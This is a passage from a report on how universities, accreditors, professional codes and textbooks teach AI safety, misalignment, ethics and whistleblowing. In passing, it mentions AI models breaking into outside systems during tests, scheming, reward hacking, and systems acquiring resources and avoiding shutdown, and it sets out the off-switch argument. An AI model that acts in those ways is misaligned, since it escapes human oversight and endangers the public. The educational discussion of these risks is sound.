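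The autumn 2026 version covered the more alarming subjects sooner, with AI's hacking abilities in the second lecture and self-improvement in the fourth, according to the course blog (Barak, 2026).

### Princeton and Stanford

Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025), Peter Henderson's spring seminar, is a different course from the Princeton one that Tan and colleagues examined. In its main exercise, a debate, one student presents a research paper, two defend it and two attack it, and the audience scores the paper before and after the debate. These debates count for 35% of the grade. A research project counts for half and begins with a short grant proposal arguing that the work is worth doing.

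The readings on misalignment were extensive. A week on specifying goals included several papers on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. Henderson also assigned work on present harms, such as a study of software that screens calls to a child maltreatment hotline. In the governance weeks, students could read about using tort law (the law of compensation for harm) to reduce catastrophic risk, or about AI and autocracy. Because students chose which papers to debate, they could finish the course without preparing one on catastrophe.

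The critics' role gives students more practice in objecting than anything on the Harvard schedule, although criticizing a paper in a seminar is much safer than challenging an employer. The course description defines the goal as systems that are safe and "aligned with the intention of their builder". That goal is not enough for an engineer whose employer intends something harmful. The weeks on regulation and concentrated power cover some of what is missing, but mainly from the standpoint of courts and governments.

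Stanford's CS120 (2024) is an introductory course with weekly quizzes, a final project and graded peer review. Its creator, Max Lamparth, focused on current systems, and one of his lectures was titled "Needs for AI Safety Today: Beyond the Hype". The more speculative questions came near the end, with one class on whether an intelligent system would want anything and a final one on how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. According to the syllabus, white men in rich countries have produced much of the writing on existential risk, and students should consider how an author's position shapes their views.

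Lamparth and Anka Reuel led Stanford's AI governance course (2025), where responsibility meant shaping policy. Students wrote either a series of two-page papers or one long paper, on topics such as copyright, model testing and the EU's AI Act. One session covered "safe harbor" rules, which would protect outside researchers from legal threats when they test a company's model in good faith. That session is about as close as any of these syllabi come to covering a duty to warn others. The course covered the arguments for and against existential risk only in the last week.

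### A philosophy department's version

The course that gave the most time to catastrophic risk was for students with no background in AI and possibly little in philosophy. Its instructor taught it at Queens College in New York in autumn 2023 and published the plan as *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)*.

After three weeks on how AI works, the class spent a week on the stakes, with a reading from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and an intellectual history of human extinction. The next week's readings were a taxonomy of the risks of language models and a paper on loss of control. Students then read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on superintelligence. Weeks eight and nine covered the classic argument for why a capable system might be dangerous. It combines the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, with the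 claim that very different goals give a system similar reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

A computer science student can spend a semester measuring deception in models without examining that argument. The philosophy students examined it closely, then moved on to machine consciousness and what people owe to future generations. Their course had one week on technical alignment, so they had much less opportunity to learn how real models behave.

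The reading list also tilts toward people who take the danger seriously. Bostrom appears in four weeks. One commenter suggested adding David Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis" to the week on that subject. This would have helped, because students who mostly read one side can't easily tell settled points from contested ones.

The course came closest to covering professional duty in week twelve, which included Sheila Jasanoff's chapter "Risk and Responsibility". The final unit, on what people can do now, had only two weeks, one on technical alignment and one on governance. The instructor hoped that some students would consider a career in safety research. As in the other syllabi, no week was about declining to build something.

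### What goes wrong

An instructor about to teach an AI safety course for the fourth time warned that students may conclude that catastrophe is inevitable, because the problem looks too hard and the time too short. The instructor had mostly anticipated such problems rather than seen them in class. The proposed remedy is to emphasise current work on alignment and governance and show students how they could join it. The instructor was also adding the debate over pausing AI development to the course.

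The remedy makes sense as a way to improve morale, but a problem can still be too hard for the many people working on it. A psychology student who doesn't plan to join them may not feel much better. The proposed pause is useful here because it gives students something to consider besides a research career.

Students who enjoy building things may dismiss the danger, and some regard alignment as less important than AI ethics. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* explains that most existing teaching materials assumed readers unusually open to the idea of existential risk, which made them unsuitable for recruiting machine learning researchers.

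In Harvard's official course evaluation (Harvard, 2025), 44 of the 65 students responded, and 23 of the 35 who rated the course overall called it excellent. Despair does not seem to have been the main problem. One student had learned not to fear AI's rapid growth, and another took misalignment somewhat more seriously but still expected mundane harms, such as scams and lost jobs. Several described parts of the material as speculative, and many wanted clearer instructions and more technical work. Barak had also worried about this balance, and called the course a "tasting menu" because it covered no topic in much depth.

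Of the 32 students who answered a question about how much the course had affected their plans for study or work, 18 chose "quite a bit" or "very much". Half the class did not answer. Students had to complete a research assignment to apply, so many were probably already inclined toward the field.

### A teacher employed by OpenAI

One Harvard student wrote that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The student wanted more open argument, including with the guest speakers, and objected that posting recordings of almost every class on YouTube discouraged controversy.

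This objection is more serious than the worry that Barak might favour OpenAI's models. An instructor can treat every company fairly and still skip the question of whether any of them should be building these systems, which matters a great deal to a student with a job offer from one.

Besides disclosing the conflict, Barak encouraged students to use several companies' models and told them whom to contact with concerns. He also invited speakers from outside OpenAI, but admitted that OpenAI's were easier to get and that he was not yet sure how well he was handling the problem. Many students valued his connection to OpenAI because it gave them access to people and discussions that few universities can offer.

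Of the ten guest speakers on the schedule, four worked for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Google DeepMind. Inviting speakers from several companies is a reasonable safeguard against favouring one of them, but it does less to challenge the assumption, presumably shared by those eight speakers, that a responsible person can work for an AI developer.

The complaint about discussion was not typical, since 27 of the 29 students who answered felt comfortable expressing views on controversial topics. But students can feel comfortable in a class where the hardest question never comes up. An unrecorded session with someone who has turned down such a job would address much of the objection and add the missing material on refusal.

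A company can also support a course by providing free software, which gives it far less influence over the course than employing the instructor does. UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) thanks the AI company Thinking Machines for giving students access to its model-training tool, and states that this does not influence grading or content.

### The dispute over class time

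Class time spent on how quickly AI might improve itself can't be spent on biased hiring software. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile is part of a wider dispute between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sets out the main arguments.

They call the case against focusing on catastrophic risk the distraction argument, and cite an essay in *Wired* by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru as one of its sources. According to this argument, a preoccupation with unlikely disasters takes talent, money and attention away from harms that are already happening, mostly to marginalised people, who then have to wait for justice until someone has dealt with a speculative future.

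As an argument about teaching, this is stronger against some courses than others. In the American AI ethics syllabi that Hooper analysed, topics about the future made up about 3% of the total, so removing them would free very little time. In an AI safety course, these topics do take time from other subjects. Barak's early plan for the Harvard course included bias, but none of the 13 sessions on the published schedule was about it. One student also complained that Barak repeatedly mentioned critics of AI's effect on the climate, with whom he partly disagreed, but never opened the subject for class discussion.

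Barak's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* takes the opposing view, that leaving out catastrophic risk would misinform the people who will build these systems. He notes that informed people have predicted everything from utopia to catastrophe, and that even forecasters who expect rapid progress sometimes underestimate it. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at less than 8%, but it did. If experts are this uncertain, a course that covers only present harms gives students a false impression of what is settled.

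One bad forecast about mathematics is weak evidence about the odds of extinction. But since the break-ins by Anthropic's models, the case for teaching misalignment no longer depends on forecasts, and an engineer who has never heard of reward hacking is badly prepared, whatever they think about the risk of extinction. How many hours to spend on extinction itself is still a matter of judgement. Stanford's governance course sensibly presented both sides, but it did so in one session shared with several other topics, which is not much time.

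Some safety researchers complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague for an engineer to act on when training a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. The complaint is sometimes right, but it is an odd reason to prefer catastrophic risk, since "don't let AI take over" is no easier to turn into code. Both subjects need exercises that connect the concern to something a student can test.

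Roytburg and Miller argue that AI safety and AI ethics need each other. They say safety researchers' tools for examining a model's internals could help auditors find bias, and ethics researchers' methods for involving the public could help determine which "human values" a model should follow. They also propose joint tests in which a model must resist jailbreaking and treat different groups fairly at the same time. Failures of safety and fairness can also have the same cause. A hiring program that copies past prejudice and an agent that games its scoring rule both optimize a measure that differs from what people wanted.

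Roytburg and Miller measured how far apart the fields of AI safety and AI ethics are. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. Only 9.5% of these matched keywords from both fields. They then mapped co-authorships, and report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

That figure seems to describe only specialists. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that matched both fields, and the published percentages fit together exactly if the calculation leaves those people out. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety specialists' collaborations were with each other, which implies about 36 collaborations with ethics specialists for every 100 between safety specialists. The equivalent figure for ethics, 68.2%, then implies about 77 between ethics specialists.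 So 177 of these 213 collaborations, or 83.1%, are within a field, and none of the 213 involves anyone who works on both.

The specialists do collaborate within their own field more than chance would predict, since random pairing would put only about half of their collaborations there. But half of the regular authors already work in both fields. Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields is fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors are on 58% of the shortest paths between them. However, the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of that concentration would exist in any network where a few people have many co-authors.

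Universities recruit instructors from among these researchers, and a specialist who has never worked with the other field will probably find it harder to teach. Still, more people seem able to teach both than the headline figure indicates, and Henderson's reading list shows that it is possible. Combining the fields saves the most time on methods, because students can learn once how to test a model and then test for both prejudice and deception. It saves much less time on questions such as how suddenly AI could improve itself, which have no close counterpart in the study of present harms. Instructors who want to cover those questions still have to cut something else.

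## Curriculum guidelines, professional codes and textbooks

The AI safety courses described above exist mainly because individual instructors wanted to teach them. Professional societies and accreditors influence most computing degrees and ask for some ethics, but neither the main curriculum guidelines nor the main American accreditor requires any teaching on misalignment or catastrophic risk. Professional codes go further on the duty to act. Under these codes, engineers should report dangers, and ACM's code recognizes that this may mean whistleblowing, which few of the syllabi mention.

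### Guidelines for computer science degrees

The current guidelines are ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI's *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (2024), usually shortened to CS2023. ACM is a large society for computing professionals, IEEE-CS is the computing branch of the electrical engineers' society, and AAAI is a society of AI researchers. Universities do not have to follow the guidelines.

Every graduate must know the "CS Core" topics, which the societies deliberately kept to a minimum, according to ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI's *Executive Summary* (2024). They recommend "KA Core" topics (KA stands for knowledge area) to programmes that study a subject in depth, and leave the rest optional. The topics closest to catastrophic risk and the duty to act are at different levels:

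| Topic | Level in CS2023 |
|---|---|
| Whether a product should be built at all | CS Core |
| Reporting systems or conduct that may break the law or a professional code | CS Core |
| Human autonomy and oversight of AI | CS Core |
| Ethical dissent and whistleblowing | KA Core |
| Raising ethical concerns at work | KA Core |
| Autonomous weapons and human control of robots | Optional |
| Misalignment, loss of control, catastrophic risk | Absent from the AI area |

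So every graduate should learn how to report a problem, but only some will study what to do when the report goes nowhere.

Even the core topics get little time. Professional ethics has two core hours for seven topics, or about 17 minutes each if an instructor divides the time evenly. The topic that covers whether to build a product also covers negligence, warranties and the disclosure of security flaws.

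The task force reports that the hours for society, ethics and the profession doubled, from 16 in the 2013 edition to 32. This is misleading, because 14 of the 32 are KA Core hours, which not every graduate is expected to receive. The 2013 edition also had two levels, but it expected programmes to cover nearly all of both. The hours a typical graduate should receive have therefore risen from about 16 to 18.

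ACM's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* assigns three of the AI area's 12 core hours to applications and societal impact. The allocation was two hours until a reviewer asked for more emphasis on ethics, according to ACM's *AI Gamma Revision Report* (2023), and the extra hour also has to cover generative models. In that time, students should work through at least one application of AI, learn what chatbots and image generators do badly, and survey fairness, explainability, privacy, oversight and sustainability.

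In the suggested introductory AI course, 4 of the 38 hours cover societal impact. ACM recommends spreading those hours through the technical material, much as embedded modules do, instead of holding a separate session.

Misalignment would fit easily into the core, which already includes agents that pursue goals, reinforcement learning, and handling "underspecified or ill-posed problems". An instructor could combine these in one lecture on systems that achieve the stated goal but not the intended one. The committee did not ask for that lecture, but it urged instructors to keep up with advances after 2023, which is a good reason to add it.

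Blumenthal, who served on the CS2023 steering committee, Rudra and Schnabel write in *Multiple Approaches for Teaching Responsible Computing* (2025) that computing ethics as a whole has moved from codes of conduct and risk management towards the effects of computing on people and the environment. In principle, this broader view makes room for catastrophic risks such as human extinction, but it may also leave less time for teaching what an individual engineer should do about a dangerous product.

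### Accreditation

Accreditation has more force than guidelines, because a programme that fails to meet the criteria can lose its accredited status. ABET is the main accreditor of engineering and computing degrees in the United States. Its accreditation is voluntary, and some well-known computer science departments do without it.

ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025), which apply to reviews in 2026–27, require graduates to be able to recognise professional responsibilities and make informed judgements "based on legal and ethical principles". The curriculum must also cover the effects of computing on individuals, organisations and society. ABET doesn't specify hours for either requirement.

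ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025) are stronger than its computing criteria because they include the ability to design with public health, safety and welfare in mind, which the computing outcomes do not mention. ABET accredits software engineering degrees under the engineering criteria and computer science degrees under the computing criteria. Two people working on the same AI model could therefore both have accredited degrees, though only one of their programmes had to show that it taught design for public safety.

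Neither set of criteria requires any teaching on AI catastrophes. An accredited computer science degree need not cover AI at all. In February 2025 the board of CSAB, the society that leads on ABET's computing criteria, voted against advancing a proposal to require substantial coverage of AI.

The main recent change to the computing ethics outcome narrowed it. *'Do I Have to Take This Class?'* (2025), a review of ethics requirements in computer science degrees, quotes earlier wording that also required graduates to take account of diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Moody (2025), in *STEM Accreditor Drops DEIA From Its Standards*, reported that ABET removed all such references from its criteria in response to federal pressure. The CS2023 guidelines still give these subjects two core hours, so programmes that follow them teach material that ABET no longer requires.

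ABET is close to adopting separate accreditation criteria for AI degrees. Its computing commission approved them in July 2026, and CSAB (2026) expected final approval on 6 November, with the criteria taking effect in autumn 2027. The version published for comment requires a degree in AI or machine learning to include at least 42 credit hours of AI coursework, with "Ethics and responsible AI" as one of seven fundamental topics. It does not define responsible AI, so a programme could probably meet the ethics requirement with classes on bias and privacy alone.

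CSAB (2026) also describes proposals for every accredited computing programme, and ABET will take final action on them in autumn 2027. One would add the responsible use of AI to the required curriculum, though this might mean little more than checking a chatbot's code before relying on it. Another would define "professional responsibilities", which could matter more because the ethics outcome depends on that phrase. If the definition included a duty to warn the public, every accredited programme would have to prepare students for it.

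### The ACM and IEEE codes

Professional codes are a core topic in CS2023, so a student may first read about whistleblowing in a code, even at a university that never teaches whistleblowing separately.

ACM's 2018 Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct requires members, as part of their duty to avoid harm, to report signs of risks that might result in harm. If leaders do nothing, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. Before reporting a risk, members should assess the situation carefully, because a misguided report can itself do harm.

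The same code calls for extraordinary care in identifying and reducing the risks of machine learning systems. If developers cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess it frequently as it evolves in use, or not deploy it. This is a demanding standard for companies whose models keep behaving unexpectedly, though they can meet it by testing often enough. Because the rule concerns deployment, the general duty to avoid harm better covers the case of Anthropic's models, which broke into outside systems during tests.

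The IEEE code, revised in 2020, opens with the paramount duty to the public. Members promise to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public or the environment, and to help people understand the capabilities and social implications of new technologies, including intelligent systems. The last clause forbids retaliation against anyone who reports a violation of the code. But only individual members make these promises, so the code does not bind an employer that dismisses an engineer for speaking up.

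Neither code mentions misalignment or human extinction, but this is a small omission because a duty to report serious danger covers both without naming them. Enforcement is a bigger problem. ACM can expel a member but cannot stop anyone from working as a programmer, whereas a medical board can take away a doctor's licence. *A Review of How Whistleblowing is Studied in Software Engineering* (Hunt and Ferrario, 2022) suggests ways to make reporting harm safer and more effective, and discusses how professional bodies could support it. Such support would probably help an engineer with a worrying test result more than a stricter code would.

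### Four textbooks

Instructors can ignore a guideline more easily than the textbook they have assigned. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* is the standard introduction to AI. One of the 28 chapters in the fourth edition (2020) covers philosophy, ethics and safety, but the case for worrying about misalignment begins in the first chapter. Russell and Norvig argue that machines should not pursue a fixed objective, because people cannot state everything they want completely and correctly. A mistake in the objective could do more damage as machines become more capable. Norvig also sat on the committee that wrote the AI part of CS2023, which makes the subject's absence there more surprising.

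Their remedy is to build machines that are unsure what people want. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan is worth somewhere between −40 and +60 to its user, with every value equally likely. Acting immediately is worth 10 on average. If the robot first gives the user a chance to switch it off, the user will stop any plan worth less than zero. The plan has a 60% chance of being worth more than zero, in which case it is worth 30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, so the robot does better by leaving the off switch alone.

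The argument depends on the robot's uncertainty, because a robot already convinced that its plan is good gains nothing by waiting. The benefit of waiting also shrinks if users often make mistakes. The lesson is mainly about design, and the book has much less advice for an engineer whose employer prefers the fixed objective.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, opens his 2024 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, with a chapter that divides catastrophic risks into malicious use, competitive races, organisational accidents and rogue AI. Other chapters cover safety engineering, collective action and governance. Only one of the eight chapters has catastrophic risk in its title, but a broad count would include most of the book, so textbooks are as hard to code as syllabi. Hendrycks's recommendations, which include safety research, legal liability for developers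 and international coordination, are mostly tasks for researchers, companies and governments, although he also wants organisations to have a safety culture in which employees question decisions.

Mark Coeckelbergh takes nearly the opposite view in *AI Ethics* (2020). One of its 12 chapters is about superintelligence, which he discusses alongside Frankenstein and older stories of creations that escape their makers. He shares the worry behind the distraction argument, and most of the book is about privacy, responsibility, bias and policy. He advises building ethics into design and involving more disciplines and more of the public. The book is a useful corrective to hype, but it predates what AI agents did in 2026.

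An older engineering text is more helpful on what to do about a manager who ignores a danger. The 2009 edition of *Engineering Ethics: Concepts and Cases*, by Charles Harris, Michael Pritchard and Michael Rabins, has no chapter on AI catastrophe, but it covers the Challenger space shuttle, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had advised against the launch. It also distinguishes ways of disobeying an employer, including open protest and declining to take part.

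They also discuss the philosopher Richard De George's tests for whistleblowing. Under these tests, whistleblowing is permissible if the product threatens serious harm and the engineer has told a superior and exhausted the channels inside the company. It becomes a duty if the engineer also has documents that would convince an impartial observer and strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

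Those last two conditions are hard to meet for a catastrophe that has not happened. The documents may consist of test results that experts interpret differently, and a competitor might release a similar system anyway. Under De George's conditions, an engineer worried about loss of control would often be allowed to speak out but seldom obliged to. A student would need at least two of these four books to understand both the danger and the options for objecting.

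### How professional bodies describe the public

Engineers' duty to protect the public also depends on how they picture the public. Lambrinidou and Canney (2017), in *Engineers' Imaginaries of "the Public"*, studied 14 documents, including three codes of ethics, ABET's engineering criteria and reports from the US National Academy of Engineering. Three reviewers built a codebook with 99 categories. The most common message overall was that engineers benefit the public.

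The two most common descriptions of the public, each found in 23 passages, were as people in "developing" countries and as people who lack information, usually about what engineers do. Only seven passages described the public as taking an active part in engineering. None of the ten most common descriptions appeared in any of the codes of ethics, so although the codes put the public first, they seem to give little idea of who the public is.

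The totals partly reflect the choice of documents. One was a National Academy report about improving public understanding of engineering, which would naturally describe people as uninformed. The study also includes no professional code for computing, since IEEE is represented only by its strategic plan. The distinction still matters for catastrophic risk because if people are participants, rather than merely uninformed, they should have a say in whether to accept the danger as well as an explanation from engineers.

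Rottmann (2025), in *Science, Business, and Public good*, examined the websites and ethical codes of eight engineering organisations in Canada and the United States. Those for civil engineers emphasised safety and sustainability, those for mining engineers emphasised industrial development, and those for biomedical engineers emphasised health. All eight promised to serve the public good, but they presented it as a product of industrial innovation. Rottmann suggests this may help explain why economic interests so often take priority in practice.

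Rottmann began from the belief that professional practice "cannot be accidentally ethical in capitalist economies", and a more sympathetic reader might read the same pages as ordinary publicity. But if innovation is how engineers serve the public, an engineer who declines to build something appears to be withholding a benefit, and that view prepares engineers poorly to refuse a dangerous project.

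### From documents to classrooms

Guidelines and criteria are good evidence of what a programme can leave out, but much weaker evidence of what instructors teach. ABET's rules allow an accredited computer science department to award degrees to students who have never heard of misalignment. Harvard included a session on scheming that no guideline required, and a department that follows CS2023 closely may still rush through its two hours of professional ethics.

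A more prominent requirement doesn't guarantee better teaching either. SEFI's *what we assess for accreditation and what we teach need not be completely aligned* (2021), a commentary from the European engineering education society, points out that ABET cut its engineering outcomes from 11 to 7. Ethics became a larger share of the list, but ABET also removed or weakened the outcomes on contemporary issues and on the social and political context of engineering, which students need in order to reason about ethics.

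The catalogue of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign shows how hard it is to trace an ethics requirement to a specific class. *Mapping Ethics Integration Across Engineering Curricula* (Wiley, 2026) searched its course titles and descriptions from 2019 to 2022 and found 41 courses that mentioned ethics or a related subject. Eight were in philosophy, three were in computer science, and only one was explicitly labelled as engineering. Yet the university has many accredited engineering degrees, each of which must show that its graduates can recognise ethical responsibilities.

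Engineering students may learn ethics in a design project whose description never mentions it, in a philosophy class, or in a single lecture that is enough to satisfy the accreditor. The course catalogue cannot show which of these is the case. Wiley recommends reading the syllabi and interviewing the people who teach the courses.

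## Which ethical frameworks courses use

Instructors who publish accounts of their ethics teaching usually have students discuss cases or current topics, and in engineering they often add a professional code. By most counts, a minority of courses cover ethical theories such as utilitarianism, and few seem to depend on them. The choice of framework affects what students learn about catastrophic risk, because a code, a theory and an engineer's hazard analysis can lead to different conclusions about a small chance of enormous harm.

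### Codes, cases and discussion

The clearest counts of teaching methods come from engineering. A 2018 review co-written by Justin Hess, who studies engineering education at Purdue, covered 26 journal articles on ethics teaching in American engineering degrees. Codes of ethics were the most common method, appearing in 85% of the articles, ahead of case studies and discussion. Ethical theory appeared in 42%, and heuristics, or step-by-step procedures for working through an ethical problem, appeared in 46%.

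*A Systematic Review of the 2016 National Academy of Engineering Exemplary Ethics Programs* (Hess, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) examined 24 programmes that the academy had chosen as models. Case studies appeared in 17 programmes (71%), discussion and theory in 14 each (58%), and codes of ethics in 11 (46%).

This probably doesn't mean that engineering instructors were abandoning codes. Each programme had two pages for its description, and Hess and colleagues suspect that some authors considered their use of codes too ordinary to mention. One programme did object to codes, arguing that an engineer can know codes, theories and principles and still not know what ethical conduct requires in a particular setting. But another, a graduate course at Kansas State, had "Codes and Professionalism" in its title. The academy chose 25 of 44 proposals, so the sample is better evidence of what experts admired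 than of what most students are taught.

All 24 programmes aimed to make students notice ethical problems, and 13 aimed to improve their judgement. Only three aimed to strengthen students' motivation or commitment to act ethically. An engineer who has to object to a dangerous project needs to notice the problem, judge it well and be motivated to act, and motivation is the hardest of these to assess.

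*Teaching Ethics in Computing* (Brown, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 100 papers published between 1983 and 2022 in the ACM's computing education journals and conferences. Of these, 71 described discussions or similar activities, 76 described work that students handed in, and 59 described lectures or readings. The review did not count case studies separately. Brown and colleagues report that 76 papers mentioned no code of ethics and 26 cited a professional one. Those counts add up to more than 100, so they can't both be right, but either one means that about a quarter of the papers cited a code. Most of those cited the ACM code, and one paper cited Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics.

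Only 41 of the 100 papers explained what they meant by ethics, and only five did so by naming several ethical theories.

Newer reviews of AI ethics teaching show a similar preference for cases. Tschoppe, Katsarov and colleagues (2025), in *Conveying the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in K–12 and Academia*, selected 35 sources that an instructor could readily use in class. Case studies drawn from real events or science fiction were popular, followed by discussions and debates. Wiese, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *AI ethics education*, also found that case studies and group projects were common in courses from 2018 to early 2023.

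Instructors can judge the same case by different ethical standards. In discussing a self-driving car crash, one might ask which clause of a code of ethics the engineers broke, while another might ask whether the car saves more lives than it takes. A review would count both as case teaching. When an instructor never names a standard, students probably use whichever one they already held.

### Why the figures on theory disagree

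The published figures for theory range from 5% to 58%, mainly because the researchers were counting different things.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hess's 2018 review | Articles on engineering teaching that used philosophical theory | 42% of 26 |
| Hess and colleagues | Exemplary engineering programmes that did so | 58% of 24 |
| Brown and colleagues | Papers that defined ethics by naming several theories | 5% of 100 |
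| Garrett and colleagues | Standalone AI ethics courses that named traditional theories | 6% of 31 |
| Mittal and colleagues | Indian courses with AI ethics content that covered ethical frameworks | 24% of 75 |
| Hooper | Syllabus topics on definitions and theories | 20% of 285 |

The 5% is almost certainly too low as a measure of what courses teach, because it describes how authors defined ethics. For example, Brown and colleagues mention a computer security course that combined lectures on ethical theories with a practical lab, but the paper on it is not one of the five they counted.

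Garrett and colleagues' figure of two courses out of 31 depends on whether instructors name theories in their syllabi. Many don't, even when philosophy is central to the course. *Inside the Data Science Ethics Syllabi* classifies eight courses as philosophy-oriented, but only three of them name an ethical theory in their topic lists. The University of Florida lists consequentialism, Rice lists three theories, and Swarthmore lists seven, including feminist and Buddhist ethics. The London School of Economics instead lists subjects such as fair prediction and surveillance at work. Its students also learn "core ethics concepts", which presumably include some theory.

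Hooper's 20% is a share of topics, and one course like Swarthmore's could supply seven of the 56 topics. The category includes definitions, so a class on what "ethics" means would count even if it didn't cover Kant.

The higher figures don't measure how thoroughly programmes teach theory, since a programme counts towards the 58% whether it spends one lecture or ten weeks on it. Most of the Indian courses spent only one session on AI ethics, which leaves little time to learn a theory and apply it. Many courses probably introduce some theory, but far fewer give students enough practice to use it.

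The choice of theories is also narrow. All five papers that named several theories included consequence-based and duty-based ethics, and some added virtue ethics. Brown and colleagues found no course that taught any non-Western theory or care ethics, which starts from relationships and people's dependence on one another. Swarthmore's syllabus shows that such courses exist, but their instructors may not publish in computing education journals.

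### Alternatives to starting with theory

In a theory-first course, students learn two or three theories and then apply each to a case. Values analysis instead begins with the people a system will affect. Students work out what each group has at stake, look for conflicts, and try to find a design that avoids them. With a home security camera, for example, parents want to know their child is safe and the babysitter wants some privacy, so students might propose a visible recording light and a room without a camera. The method is closely related to value sensitive design, which treats human values as design requirements from the start. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) tested modules of this kind.

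Values analysis suits embedded modules because it ends in a design decision, which engineering students are learning to make. It also requires little philosophical background. But students can only consider the groups they think of, and the method has no rule for settling conflicts that no design can remove.

Another common starting point is a list of principles. Wiese and colleagues describe an influential list of five: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. There are many such lists. One review of 88 AI policy documents found 25 principles. Another grouped the principles in 200 documents into 17 categories, the most common of which were transparency, reliability and justice.

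Engineers can often connect a principle to a technical tool. For explicability, they might calculate how much each piece of information about a loan applicant contributed to a model's decision. This makes principles convenient to teach, but it also favours those that are easy to measure. Non-maleficence covers harms as large as a million deaths, yet a student could complete exercises on fairness and explanation without thinking about harm on that scale. A list of principles also doesn't show which should take priority when two conflict. Wiese and colleagues conclude that students need critical thinking and practice in ethical reasoning as well as principles.

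Justice-based courses examine who holds power over a technology, who profits and who is likely to suffer. One paper that Brown and colleagues reviewed argues that computer science teaching should advance peace, antiracism and social justice rather than "war, empire, and corporations". Another compares computing to an old house that has been repeatedly extended and remodelled, to help students question features of computing they had taken for granted. These courses overlap with work on diversity and inclusion, although Hess, Lin and colleagues observe in *How do ethics and diversity, equity, and inclusion relate in engineering?* that research on ethics is often separate from research on inclusion.

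Some justice-based courses take a firm political position, which students who disagree may resist. But catastrophic risk also raises a question about justice, because a dangerous system usually threatens the lives of people who would not profit from it.

Instructors can also have students compare a doubtful action with cases whose answers are already clear, a method one paper calls case-based analysis. For example, almost everyone agrees that a company must not sell brakes it knows will fail, and that it may sell a car with good brakes even though some drivers will crash. Students then ask which case a new driver-assistance feature more closely resembles. The method works well for familiar products but less well for AI catastrophes, which have no settled precedents.

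### One release decision, six ways

Suppose a company has built an AI system to manage electricity and water for 200 million people. The company estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that releasing the system will cause a million deaths. Otherwise, the system will work well and prevent some deaths from blackouts. A manager asks an engineer to approve the release.

The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the harm, or 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100. This is an average over many imaginary releases, of which 9,999 in every 10,000 kill nobody and one kills a million people.

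**A professional code** gives the engineer a clear first step, reporting the danger. But neither the ACM nor the IEEE code specifies how small a risk must be for a release to be acceptable. Some threshold is necessary because almost every power station and bridge has some chance of killing someone. An engineer could follow either code carefully and still not know whether to approve a system.

**Utilitarian reasoning** takes the benefits into account. If the system would save an expected 150 lives, against an expected loss of 100, releasing it has a net benefit of 50 lives. But the manager could also delay the release for more testing instead of approving or refusing it. If three more months of testing would halve the risk but save 15 fewer lives, the expected benefit would be 135 lives and the expected loss 50, for a net benefit of 85.

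The result also depends heavily on the risk estimate. If the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the company is wrong and the true risk is 1 in 100, the overall probability becomes 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109. That is 1,090 expected deaths, more than seven times the expected benefit.

Averaging also leaves out information. Dougherty suggests that when students reduce one problem to another, they should ask what the reduction keeps and what it loses. Reducing this risk to "100 deaths" makes it look the same as a system certain to kill 100 people. A million deaths at once could also overwhelm hospitals and governments, causing further deaths. A student who only multiplies the probability by the number of deaths would miss these further deaths, though a careful utilitarian would include them.

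**Duty-based reasoning** focuses on consent. The 200 million people have not agreed to this risk, and many may never learn of it. The engineer would ask whether those people could reasonably object, whether they share in the benefits, and whether someone with legitimate authority has accepted the risk for them.

Duty-based reasoning can leave out the number of deaths. If the victims could be any of the 200 million, each person faces a 1 in 2 million chance of dying, and each person's complaint, considered alone, may be weak. But a rule against imposing any risk of death without consent would also forbid ordinary electricity grids. A duty-based engineer needs some way to count people or set a limit on acceptable risk, which an introductory class may not cover.

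**Virtue ethics** shifts attention to the engineer's own conduct. An honest engineer would tell the manager how uncertain the estimate is, and a careful one would read the failed tests as well as the summary. Objecting to the release might take more courage than approving it, because the engineer could lose a promotion. Noticing this is useful because people under pressure often talk themselves into what is convenient. But good character doesn't determine whether the right threshold is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million, so two honest, brave engineers could disagree.

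**Values analysis** would bring in people the manager may have forgotten, such as dialysis patients who need constant power and the operators who would have to take over in an emergency. It might also lead to a better design, such as starting in one town and keeping manual controls. Its weakness is that a list of stakeholders and values may give "public safety" one line, the same as "convenience", even though a million lives are at stake.

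**Hazard analysis** comes from safety engineering, and students may learn it outside ethics classes, although one of the academy's exemplary programmes was an MIT course on engineering for safety. Engineers start from the loss they want to prevent, work backwards to the conditions that could cause it, and add controls against each. Here, the catastrophe might require the AI system to give a disastrous instruction and an automated monitor to miss it. If each failure has a 1 in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000, which could be where the company got its figure.

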